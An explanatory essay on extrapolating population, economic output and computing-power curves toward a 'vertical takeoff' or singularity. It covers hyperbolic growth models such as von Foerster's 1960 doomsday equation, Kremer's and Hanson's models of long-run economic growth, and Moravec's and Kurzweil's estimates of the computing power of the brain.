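# Extrapolating intelligence and AI capability curves to a vertical takeoff

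## What a vertical-takeoff chart claims

A vertical-takeoff chart plots a measure of progress against time and extends the line beyond the last observation until it is almost vertical. People have drawn such charts for world population (the classic case is a 1960 formula), economic output, computer speed and, more recently, the test results of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Readers usually take the steep part to mark the date of a very large change, most often the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people.

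In 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a clear example of a vertical-takeoff chart. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr plotted US gross domestic product (GDP) per person from 1870 to 2024 and added several projections to 2050. The historical growth rate was about 1.9 percent a year, through two world wars and the Great Depression, and one line continues that trend. Another adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which raises GDP per person by only a few thousand dollars by 2050. A red line climbs steeply to represent a world in which machines improve at a rapidly increasing rate until they can produce everything, and a purple line represents human extinction.

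Anyone who presents a steep line like this as a forecast makes three claims: that the series measures something real, so that a doubling of the number means something in the world; that a particular curve fits the series better than its obvious rivals; and that the curve will continue to hold beyond the data. A chart can fail on any one of these even if the other two are true. In the Dallas chart, the historical series is sound, but nobody fitted the steep line to any data. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complains that neither of the extreme lines is based on a model or regression. Wynne and Derr would probably agree, since they label both lines hypothetical and see little empirical evidence for them. In a half-joking 2026 post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen did fit curves to five series connected with AI, but only one bent toward a finite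 date. That series counted research papers about "emergent" behaviour, which measures researchers' excitement rather than machines' ability.

### Five kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so its doubling time is constant. Exponential growth can be slow. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives two examples in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*: a bank account at 1 percent interest doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23.

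Super-exponential growth is any growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Hyperbolic growth is a special case, with the form C/(t* − t)^q. As t approaches the date t*, the denominator falls to zero and the curve goes to infinity. Mathematicians call this a vertical asymptote or a finite-time singularity. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, begins to slow at an inflection point, and levels off at a ceiling.

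The shape of each curve depends on the vertical scale. On an ordinary (linear) scale, equal distances up the page stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic scale, they stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The slope on a logarithmic scale therefore shows the percentage growth rate, and a constant growth rate gives a straight line.

| Growth | Formula | Doubling time | On linear paper | On logarithmic paper |
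|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | lengthens | straight line | flattens steadily |
| Exponential | a · 2^(t/d) | constant (d) | bends upward | straight line |
| Super-exponential without an asymptote | for example a^(e^t), with a above 1 | shrinks, but the sum has no limit | bends upward | bends upward, never vertical |
| Hyperbolic | C/(t* − t)^q | shrinks, and the sum is finite | bends upward, vertical at t* | bends upward, vertical at t* |
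| Sigmoid | K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | constant at first, then lengthens | S-shaped | straight at first, then flat |

In the sigmoid's formula K is the ceiling, m the date of the inflection point and r the growth rate at the start.

A small example shows how a hyperbola differs from an exponential. With t in years, the hyperbola 100/(100 − t) and the exponential 2^(t/50) both start at 1 and double in the first 50 years.

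| Year t | Hyperbola 100/(100 − t) | Exponential 2^(t/50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 99 | 100 | 3.9 |
| 99.9 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| 100 | infinite | 4 |

The hyperbola's first doubling takes 50 years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years because 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 100. The curve's growth rate rises in proportion to its level, from 1 percent a year at 1 to 2 percent at 2 and 4 percent at 4. The exponential keeps doubling every 50 years and passes 1,000 only around year 498.

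Shrinking doubling times alone do not produce an asymptote. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) stresses a class of curves that grow faster than any exponential yet stay finite at every date, and he thinks models of AI progress have neglected it. For example, if the first doubling takes 50 years, the second half as long as the first, the third a third as long and the fourth a quarter, the doubling times are 50, 25, 16.7 and 12.5 years, and their sum grows without limit. This curve completes its tenth doubling around year 146 and its hundredth around year 259. The hyperbola, on which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, completes its tenth before year 100. The first two doublings take 50 and 25 years on both curves, so a forecaster who has seen only those two cannot tell from the doubling times whether the series will reach infinity at a finite date.

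A sigmoid is also hard to tell from an exponential early on. In a standard (logistic) sigmoid, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. Growth is 1 percent slower than a pure exponential's at 1 percent of the ceiling, a gap that noise would hide in almost any real series, and 10 percent slower at 10 percent. So the objection that every exponential eventually turns into an S is very likely right, but it doesn't help predict when. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* offers a rule for guessing with no other knowledge, using the example of a geyser with a sign showing the time since its last eruption. The median guess for the remaining wait is the time already elapsed, so a ten-year-old trend has even odds of lasting at least another ten. The rule assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment, though, and people tend to draw takeoff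 charts once a trend has become conspicuous. Knowledge of what drives the trend, or of what it is using up, should count for more than the rule.

### The knee that moves

On a linear scale, an exponential always seems to turn upward shortly before the last date plotted. If the vertical axis runs from zero to the latest value, the last doubling fills the top half of the chart and the one before it fills the next quarter. In a chart of ten doublings, the first five occupy the bottom 3 percent, where the line looks flat. When the chart is redrawn several doublings later, the stretch that looked vertical looks flat too. This happens because shifting the curve by s years only multiplies it by a constant, since 2^((t + s)/d) equals 2^(s/d) times 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time, and rescaling the vertical axis cancels that constant.

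Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* popularised these charts, wrote of exponential growth that "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". The blogger amitp (2005) replied that exponential curves do not have knees, and quoted Steve Jurvetson's remark that anyone who replots the data five years later will find that the knee has moved forward by five years. Philip Winston illustrated this with a set of drawings, which Kevin Kelly reproduces in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. In the first drawing, the curve goes vertical 30 years ahead. Winston then extends the curve, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, by ten years at a time. With each extension, the part that looked vertical now looks flat, and a new vertical part appears at the right-hand edge.

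In a comment on amitp's post, Keith Duggar pointed out that exponentials are not "scale-free", as the post claimed, because each has a characteristic time. That is why the slope on logarithmic paper can distinguish a fast exponential from a slow one, but a characteristic time doesn't give the curve a knee. Another reader objected that the knee is the moment when a technology begins to affect most people's daily lives. That moment may well exist, but the curve alone doesn't determine it. A third comment retells a French children's riddle that illustrates this. Water lilies double every day and will cover a pond on day 30, so they cover half of it on day 29 and about 3 percent on day 25. The day they cover the pond depends on its size. For an AI chart, the equivalent of the pond's size would be something like the skill level at which a machine can replace a worker, and the forecaster has to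 argue for that level separately.

Kelly concludes more broadly that the singularity is always near and the idea is therefore meaningless. He has a point about exponentials, but a hyperbola's asymptote is fixed. The curve in the example becomes infinite in year 100 whether the chart stops at year 50 or at year 99. The argument about the knee therefore doesn't apply to a real hyperbola, but because of it, the person presenting the chart has to show that the line also bends upward on a logarithmic scale.

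### Three meanings of "vertical"

Much of the disagreement about these charts comes from the word "vertical", which can mean that a line is steep on the page, that growth is faster than before, or that a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date.

How steep a curve looks depends on how the chart is drawn. Any exponential curve, even the balance of a bank account earning 1 percent interest, looks steep on a linear scale if the chart covers enough doublings.

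"Faster than before" is a claim about the world that a forecaster can check by comparing doubling times. The doubling time may shorten once, which produces a kink between two straight lines on a logarithmic chart, or it may keep shrinking. Felten doubts that it ever keeps shrinking, writing that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows super-exponentially over time. In a comment below the post, Paul Christiano offers population as a counterexample. It "once grew at 0.001%/year", then at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent, so its doubling time fell from about 70,000 years to about 70. This refutes Felten's sentence as a general statement about history. But Christiano doesn't expect growth rates to rise forever. He asks whether there is room to reach 10 percent a year, or 100, and thinks most people would call a large enough increase a singularity. At 100 percent a year the world economy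 would double annually, which would be extraordinary but still finite growth.

The claim that AI capability will reach infinity at a finite date is much stronger, because it requires doubling times to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Felten knows of no theoretical basis for expecting this, and he notes, as Ord does, that super-exponential growth is not enough to produce it. Evidence that AI progress has sped up supports the claim only if the speedup follows one rather narrow pattern.

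### Where the word "singularity" came from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician. It recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave no curve, formula or date, and did not mention intelligent machines in that sentence. The mathematician I. J. Good brought them into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

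Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, attached the word "singularity" to the argument. According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and in *Omni* magazine in January 1983 he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) explained that the name marks "a point where our models must be discarded", and added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Felten's post says Vinge borrowed the mathematical term for a growth rate that goes to infinity, but Vinge's own explanations are looser. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) used the mathematical idea of a place where some regularity breaks down, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

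Users of the hyperbolic models seldom expect infinity either. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of the term. The last is infinite progress in finite time, which he says few people, if any, find plausible. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes it. Some economists reject such models because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg replies that an abstract model need not hold for all time, and that one that fails near the asymptote can still fit the years before it. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) makes the same defence and cites a model of population growth that was accurate over a limited interval.

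The defence is fair, but it changes what anyone can learn from a fitted date. Suppose the hyperbola in the example holds until growth reaches a ceiling. Growth stops in year 87.5 if the ceiling is 8, in year 99.9 if it is 1,000, and about five weeks after that if it is a million. The asymptote has the same date in all three cases, so the date gives no information about which ceiling is the true one.

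## World population and world output as hyperbolic curves

On 4 November 1960, the journal *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, the best-known attempt to fit history to a hyperbola. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had found a simple formula that matched two thousand years of population estimates and went to infinity in 2026.

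### The doomsday equation

The simplest model of a population N is dN/dt = aN, where a is births minus deaths per person per year. If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that crowding lowers a, because members of a dense population compete for food and attract predators. That assumption produces a sigmoid curve, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes fairly well.

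Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot thought that people might be different. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a large population may act almost like a single player in a game against nature, and extra members may make everyone safer and better fed. They therefore let a rise with the size of the population, as a₀N^(1/k), which gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k), with the solution N = K/(t₀ − t)^k.

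This is the hyperbola of the previous section with different letters, and when k equals 1 the growth rate is proportional to the population.

To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and threw out any that seemed to have been copied from one another. A least-squares fit gave k = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = 179 billion ± 14 billion, and an asymptote t₀ at 2026.87 ± 5.50 years. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7 percent. On this curve, each doubling takes about half the time left before the asymptote. In 1960 there were 66 years left, so the population should have doubled by about 1993.

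They also calculated that, with the same formula, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The shrinking errors are reassuring, though none of these rulers had the population estimates that later scholars made for their times. Run backwards, the formula gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it also puts the first lone human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot treated this as a joke and conceded that the assumption of a communicating population loses its meaning so far back.

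The exact day was also a joke. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, but the article never explains the choice, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* points out. The fit had a margin of five and a half years on either side, too wide to identify a day. Von Foerster did not expect an infinite number of people either. According to the magazine Time, which covered the article in 1960, he used the equation to draw attention to the trouble that any population growing at an accelerating rate would eventually meet. He wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level. In 1960 that meant halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family, and he suggested heavy taxes on larger families as one way to do it.

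The curve was meant seriously. The article argued that technology had kept pace with population for more than a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more, a forecast that would have kept the population on the hyperbola for most of the time left. Other people also used the article as a forecast. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* recounts that a chemical-industry witness cited the article to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 to argue for pesticides, and that it appeared in a US Supreme Court abortion case in 1971.

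### How the population left the curve

In 1961, *Science* printed two batches of letters from mathematicians and demographers objecting to the forecast. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists them along with a 1962 reply in which von Foerster and his colleagues distinguished "projections" from "forecasts". One objection was that a population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy lasts. This is correct but barely weakens the forecast, because the formula's doubling time doesn't fall to nine months until the spring of 2025.

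The demographer Harold Dorn went further, predicting in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to The Week. His prediction turned out to be wrong. In 1975 James Serrin published a letter in *Science* titled "Is Doomsday on Target?", and in 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published another, titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The table compares the formula with the years in which the world's population reached each successive billion, according to the United Nations. Each growth rate is the average since the row above.

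| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Actual growth per year | Formula's growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | | |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.8 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 2011 | 7 | 12.2 | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| 2022 | 8 | 45 | 1.2% | 11.9% |

Umpleby was right that the population was still above the curve in 1987, but by then growth had been too slow for the hyperbola for roughly a decade. The population had started the period above the curve and had gained further on it during the 1960s, so it didn't fall back to the curve until the early 1990s. This delay explains why people give such different dates for the formula's failure. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the date, while the historian Alan MacEachern,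 quoted in The Week, puts the start of the shortfall at around 1993. The two dates differ by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. A hyperbola requires a growth rate that keeps rising, so someone who looks at growth rates would pick the 1960s, when the annual rate peaked at a little over 2 percent (about 2.3 percent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK).

The rate fell because people had fewer children. IBTimes UK lists the usual reasons: contraception became easier to get, more women went to school and took paid work, families moved to cities, and preferences changed. None of these is a shortage of food or space. The model allowed for deliberate control of births through the peoplo-stat, but not for billions of couples choosing smaller families while getting richer.

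The UN's 2024 projections show world population rising from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. They imply that in late 2026, the date of the asymptote, the population will be about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1 percent a year.

### A hyperbola only since 1700

The hyperbola also seems to fail at the early end. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) fitted population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N instead of the population N, a method physicists use for quantities that diverge. If N follows a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, then 1/N falls along a straight line that reaches zero at the asymptote, so both a hyperbola and any departure from one are easy to see.

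From 10,000 to about 3000 BCE, the estimates follow an ordinary exponential, with the population doubling roughly every 1,900 years. They then rise above the exponential, and for the period up to 1700 Yakovenko uses the equation

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C.

The first term gives a constant growth rate. The second adds a rate that increases with population, so the curve starts as an exponential and ends as a hyperbola. The curve fitted to this long period has its asymptote at the year 3130. Around 1700 the estimates depart from that curve too, and growth becomes about four times as fast. The same equation with new constants fits the three centuries to 2000. The curve for those centuries is almost a pure hyperbola, with its asymptote at 2030. If population had stayed on the older curve, it would be about 0.8 billion today.

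Von Foerster claimed that Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, could have come within 110 years of the right date. That is hard to reconcile with an asymptote that moves by eleven centuries when the data pass 1700. If Yakovenko is right, population growth did not follow a single hyperbola that she could have found. Yakovenko's date of 2030 is close to the original 2026, but both come mainly from the steep growth of recent centuries, so their agreement is little evidence about the other ten thousand years.

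Even for the recent period the date is less firm than it looks. Yakovenko discusses an earlier study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who had data up to 2000 and tried three asymptotes. Placing it in 2030, 2040 or 2050 gave exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A later asymptote can make up for its lateness with a larger exponent, and from the data to 2000 one could defend any of the three. Yakovenko settles on 2030 by including the years after 2000, when growth slowed, but this requires him to assume a shape for the slowdown:

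N = C/√((t* − t)² + τ²), with τ = 32 years.

Far from t*, this is the old hyperbola. Close to t*, the extra term keeps the denominator above zero, so the curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of going to infinity. The curve is roughly symmetrical, so the population then falls about as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062. This symmetry comes from the chosen function, since there are no data yet from after the peak. The UN projects a peak half a century later and two billion higher, and its figure for late 2026 is already slightly above Yakovenko's maximum (he used World Bank figures, which are a little lower). The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier modified the hyperbola with a function that levels off and never declines. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's function because it would require population growth, in people per year, to be fastest in 2030, when it has already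 peaked. Still, the same hyperbola can evidently lead to very different forecasts, depending on how one removes the infinity.

Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His evidence is that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population between 1700 and 2000. That is weak evidence, because any two series that rise steeply over the same centuries will correlate fairly well.

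The timing raises a further doubt, since much of the eighteenth-century population growth took place in China, long before it industrialised.

### More people, more ideas

A curve is more believable as a forecast if we know what drives it. Yakovenko derives his equation from a loop in which a growing population adds to knowledge, and knowledge raises the population's growth rate. Fowler had already argued in *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983) that the yearly increase depends on the square of the population, as it would under such a loop. The economist Michael Kremer gave the loop its standard form in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

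Kremer's model has two parts, the first of which comes from Malthus. With a fixed amount of land, output is A·N^α, where A is the level of technology, N is the population, and α is less than 1, so each additional farmer adds less than the one before. Whenever output per person rises above subsistence, people have more surviving children, and the population grows until output per person falls back to subsistence. Better technology therefore eventually raises the population rather than income per person. If α is one half, for example, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 2 percent more people.

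In the other part, on invention, Kremer assumes that everyone has the same small chance of having a useful idea, and that everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas, and A grows at a rate gN, where g measures how inventive each person is. Combining the two parts gives a population growth rate of gN/(1 − α). This rate is proportional to the population, as in von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1.

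Kremer tested this on population estimates reaching back a million years. He compared the growth rate in each period with the population at its start, and found that the two rose roughly in proportion for most of history. He also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another when the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BCE: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most land and people should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them. By 1500 the Old World had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Tasmania's technology was simpler than Australia's, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

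The comparison of regions is the more persuasive of the two tests because it doesn't depend on guesses about how fast the world's population grew in 8000 BCE. But it has only five cases, and the big regions had advantages besides size. The Old World, for instance, had most of the large animals that people could domesticate.

In Kremer's model, as in Malthus's, extra output leads to more people, who then have more ideas. Once incomes had risen far enough, families began to have fewer children, which broke this feedback loop, and Kremer extended his model to allow for the change. Extra output now mostly became higher incomes and more machinery, such as tractors, which can replace farm workers but can't invent anything. Countries can still increase the number of researchers by educating more of their people, but not indefinitely if the population has stopped growing. Machines that could do research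 would restore the loop by turning extra output into extra ideas, which is why the model still appears in arguments about AI.

### World output: a smooth curve or a few jumps

World output, like world population, has stopped following a hyperbola. Its doubling time shortened over thousands of years, stopped shortening in about the 1960s, and has since lengthened somewhat. Output is population multiplied by income per person, so faster growth in income per person could in principle have kept it on the curve after population growth slowed. People who extrapolate output therefore have to explain both the long acceleration and the lack of acceleration over the last sixty years.

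The economist Robin Hanson explains these curves as a series of jumps in the growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a few exponential growth modes, each much faster than the one before. He also added a mode for the growth of animal brains before humans existed, which preceded those for hunting, farming and industry.

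| Mode | Doubling time | Speedup over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | about 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If another growth mode arrived with a similar speedup, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode within the next century, with a doubling time in days instead of years. The caution is warranted because only two of the speedups, those to farming and to industry, come from the output series. The first row measures something else. The figure for industry also reflects the fitted curve more than actual growth. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12 percent a year, which the world economy has never sustained. In Hanson's fit, industry adds to farming instead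 of displacing it, so the changeover is gradual and the full industrial rate comes late.

David Roodman, by contrast, kept the hyperbola but added chance in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. In his model, a larger economy tends to grow faster, but random shocks push output above or below the trend, so the model produces a range of possible histories, each with a probability. Fitted to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, it gave a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite. Roodman read the infinity as a sign that the system is unstable over the long run, not as a literal forecast. In some of his larger models, which include natural resources, output booms and then collapses.

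Roodman's model includes random shocks, so one can calculate how surprising each new observation should have been. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted, and output in recent decades has been near the low end of its predicted range. A single low observation would mean little, but the model treats each shock as independent of the last, so decades of slow growth in a row suggest that something the model leaves out has changed. The obvious candidate is the fall in fertility.

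Ben Garfinkel doubts that the early data can support either a hyperbola or the date at which it goes vertical. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he argued that estimates of ancient population and output are too poor to distinguish smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps, and that many are little better than guesses. On Yakovenko's figures, for example, population before 3000 BCE grew by about 0.036 percent a year. If the earlier of two estimates a thousand years apart is 50 percent too high, the calculated growth rate will be too low by roughly 0.04 percentage points a year, which is enough to hide all of that growth.

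Kremer's comparison of growth rates with population levels has the same problem. Before 1500, the population was always below about half a billion and growth was almost always below 0.1 percent a year, so nearly all of history sits in one corner of the chart and the recent centuries determine the slope of the line. A world that jumped from slow farming growth to fast industrial growth would produce a similar chart.

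There is also a mathematical reason why the two accounts are hard to separate. For any date before t*,

1/(t* − t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−s(t* − t)) ds,

which means that a hyperbola is exactly a sum of exponentials with every possible growth rate s, each taking over from slower ones as t* comes nearer. Hanson's account has three or four exponentials where the hyperbola has infinitely many. To tell them apart, one would need data good enough to reveal the flat stretches between the jumps, where the growth rate stays constant for a long time, and those are the stretches for which the data are worst.

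A defender of the smooth curve can reply that the estimates are too poor to establish jumps as well as to rule them out, and that a hyperbola describes the whole record with fewer constants. Random shocks can also make a smooth process look jumpy, which is part of the point of Roodman's model. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to have found exactly three growth modes. It is less useful for defending a date such as 2047, because the date depends on the growth rate having risen with the size of the economy throughout the record and continuing to do so.

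Growth has sped up enormously, whichever account is right. No plausible error in the ancient estimates could raise the growth of foragers or early farmers to the modern economy's rate of about 3 percent a year. Both accounts also allow for another acceleration. On a hyperbola, growth should be faster now than ever before, whereas on Hanson's account it can stay constant for many doublings and then change abruptly. The last sixty years fit Hanson's account better, but they fit equally well with a hyperbola whose underlying feedback loop has broken, in which case another acceleration need not follow.

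### Looking for an acceleration in the economic accounts

Yale economist William Nordhaus used modern economic statistics rather than ancient history. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in a journal in 2021, he asked what these statistics should look like if computing were about to make growth accelerate without limit. He considered two ways this could happen.

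How much fast progress in computing raises overall growth depends on what people buy. Productivity rises very quickly in the making of computers and software, so their prices fall. If people respond by spending a growing share of their income on these goods, the fast sector becomes a larger part of the economy and raises the average growth rate. If that share shrinks, slower sectors make up more of the economy and average growth falls. A sector that grows by 10 percent a year adds half a percentage point to overall growth when it makes up 5 percent of the economy, but only a quarter of a point if its share falls by half. For computing to keep raising the growth rate, it must improve quickly and buyers must want much more of it as it gets cheaper.

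The other route is through production, and it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital, especially computers and software, can replace workers. If the elasticity is above 1, capital does more and more of the work as it gets cheaper, and the share of income going to the owners of capital rises toward 100 percent. Labour then no longer limits output. The economy can invest part of its output in more machines, which produce more output, and growth keeps getting faster as computing power improves. If the elasticity is below 1, the supply of workers still limits output, however many machines there are.

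Each route produces measurable signs before growth explodes: a rising share of spending on information goods, a rising share of income going to capital, more capital per unit of output, and faster growth in productivity and wages. Nordhaus tested for these signs, and most of the tests were negative. In particular, productivity growth was not accelerating. Capital's share of income had risen, as the theory requires, but so slowly that an explosion by that route would still be on the order of a century away. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

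These tests are better than most of the historical fits because they examine the mechanism as well as the curve and use data collected at the time. Their weakness is that they also extrapolate. A share of income that has risen slowly for decades could rise quickly if machines suddenly became able to do a much wider range of work, and Nordhaus's figures predate the recent advances in AI. But anyone who argues this accepts that the economic record up to that point contains no sign of the coming acceleration, and has to look for evidence in what the machines can do.

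## Computing power, brains and school grades as measures of intelligence

For most of the history of computing, nobody had a general measure of what machines could do, so forecasters plotted something easier to count, such as the computing power that $1,000 would buy. They labeled one height on the vertical axis "mouse" and a higher one "human". These labels make a chart of inputs look like a chart of intelligence, letting readers take a projection of how much faster computers will be and read off a date for machines as clever as people. Hanson similarly used the size of animal brains to extend his growth modes back before humans.

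### From the retina to the whole brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated where the label "human" belongs on a scale of computing power. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot-vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

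The weak step is scaling by volume. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by the number of neurons would give a figure a hundred times lower. He did scale by neurons in the 1980s, but Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't show that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina.

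Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each. Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, one thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one thirtieth efficient at chess, and he took this as support for his estimate. But he had no independent figure for Kasparov's efficiency, and if the brain estimate had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have seemed about as plausible.

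To estimate when human-like machines would arrive, Moravec assumed they would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. He plotted computing power per $1,000 for 150 computers built since 1900, and the curve bent upward even on a logarithmic scale. The doubling time had fallen from two years after World War II to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. Extending the curve, he projected that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

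He also explained why fifty years of AI research had achieved so little. Computers improved enormously between 1960 and 1990, but research groups multiplied and bought cheaper machines, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the computing power available to AI programs doubled every year, and programs began to recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. This history is better evidence than the chess comparison that ability follows hardware, although programming methods changed in the same years. His own predicted dates had moved a good deal by then. In 1974 he had put the brain at 10^12 operations a second and thought an Apollo-scale project could reach that in about ten years.

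### Calculations per second for $1,000

Ray Kurzweil drew the best-known version of the chart, with horizontal lines for the brains of an insect, a mouse, a human and all humans together. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated the human line by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He multiplied this by ten billion people to get the top line. He projected that $1,000 would buy the equivalent of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049.

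The top line shows how little height on this axis has to do with intelligence. Ten billion brains do ten billion times as much computing as one, so they sit ten powers of ten above a single person. Moravec's scale puts a housefly at 100 MIPS, only six powers of ten below a person. The step from one person to everybody is therefore much larger on this axis than the step from a fly to a person.

Kurzweil fitted his curve to 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. With S for calculations per second per $1,000 and y for the year, it is

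log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11.

This is a super-exponential curve without an asymptote, the kind that Ord thinks modellers have neglected. Its doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to a little over one year in 2000. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book, Kurzweil considers equations that reach infinity but sets them aside, partly because the data so far match a curve that doesn't.

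The same appendix gives 10^16 calculations a second for a machine that does what the brain's regions do, and 10^19 for one that also simulates the important details of every neuron and connection. Kurzweil defends such loose numbers by arguing that even a large error moves the date by only a few years. This is true on his curve, but it depends on how fast prices fall. The table starts from the curve's value for 2000 and shows when $1,000 would buy each level of computing power, both if the doubling time kept shrinking and if it stayed fixed.

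| Calculations per second | Kurzweil's curve | Doubling every 1.2 years | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2017 | 2018 | 2031 |
| 10^16 | 2023 | 2026 | 2044 |
| 10^19 | 2032 | 2038 | 2064 |
| 10^26 (all human brains) | 2049 | 2066 | 2110 |

A thousandfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date when the curve reaches the human level by about nine years, or by twenty if prices halve every two years. The error could be larger. Dettmers (2015) argues that proteins and changing gene activity process information inside neurons even when the neurons are not firing, which would add several powers of ten to the estimate. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* proposes measuring how fast signals travel between the brain's parts instead, since a computer can be quick at arithmetic and slow at moving data. On that measure, the price trend might reach the human level at a different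 date.

### What the hardware reached

Moravec's hardware forecast looks good. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $999, does about 5.6 × 10^13 ordinary 32-bit calculations a second. That is a little over half his figure for the brain, five years before his deadline. (A whole computer costs more than its graphics card, but a 1998 dollar was also worth more than a 2025 one.)

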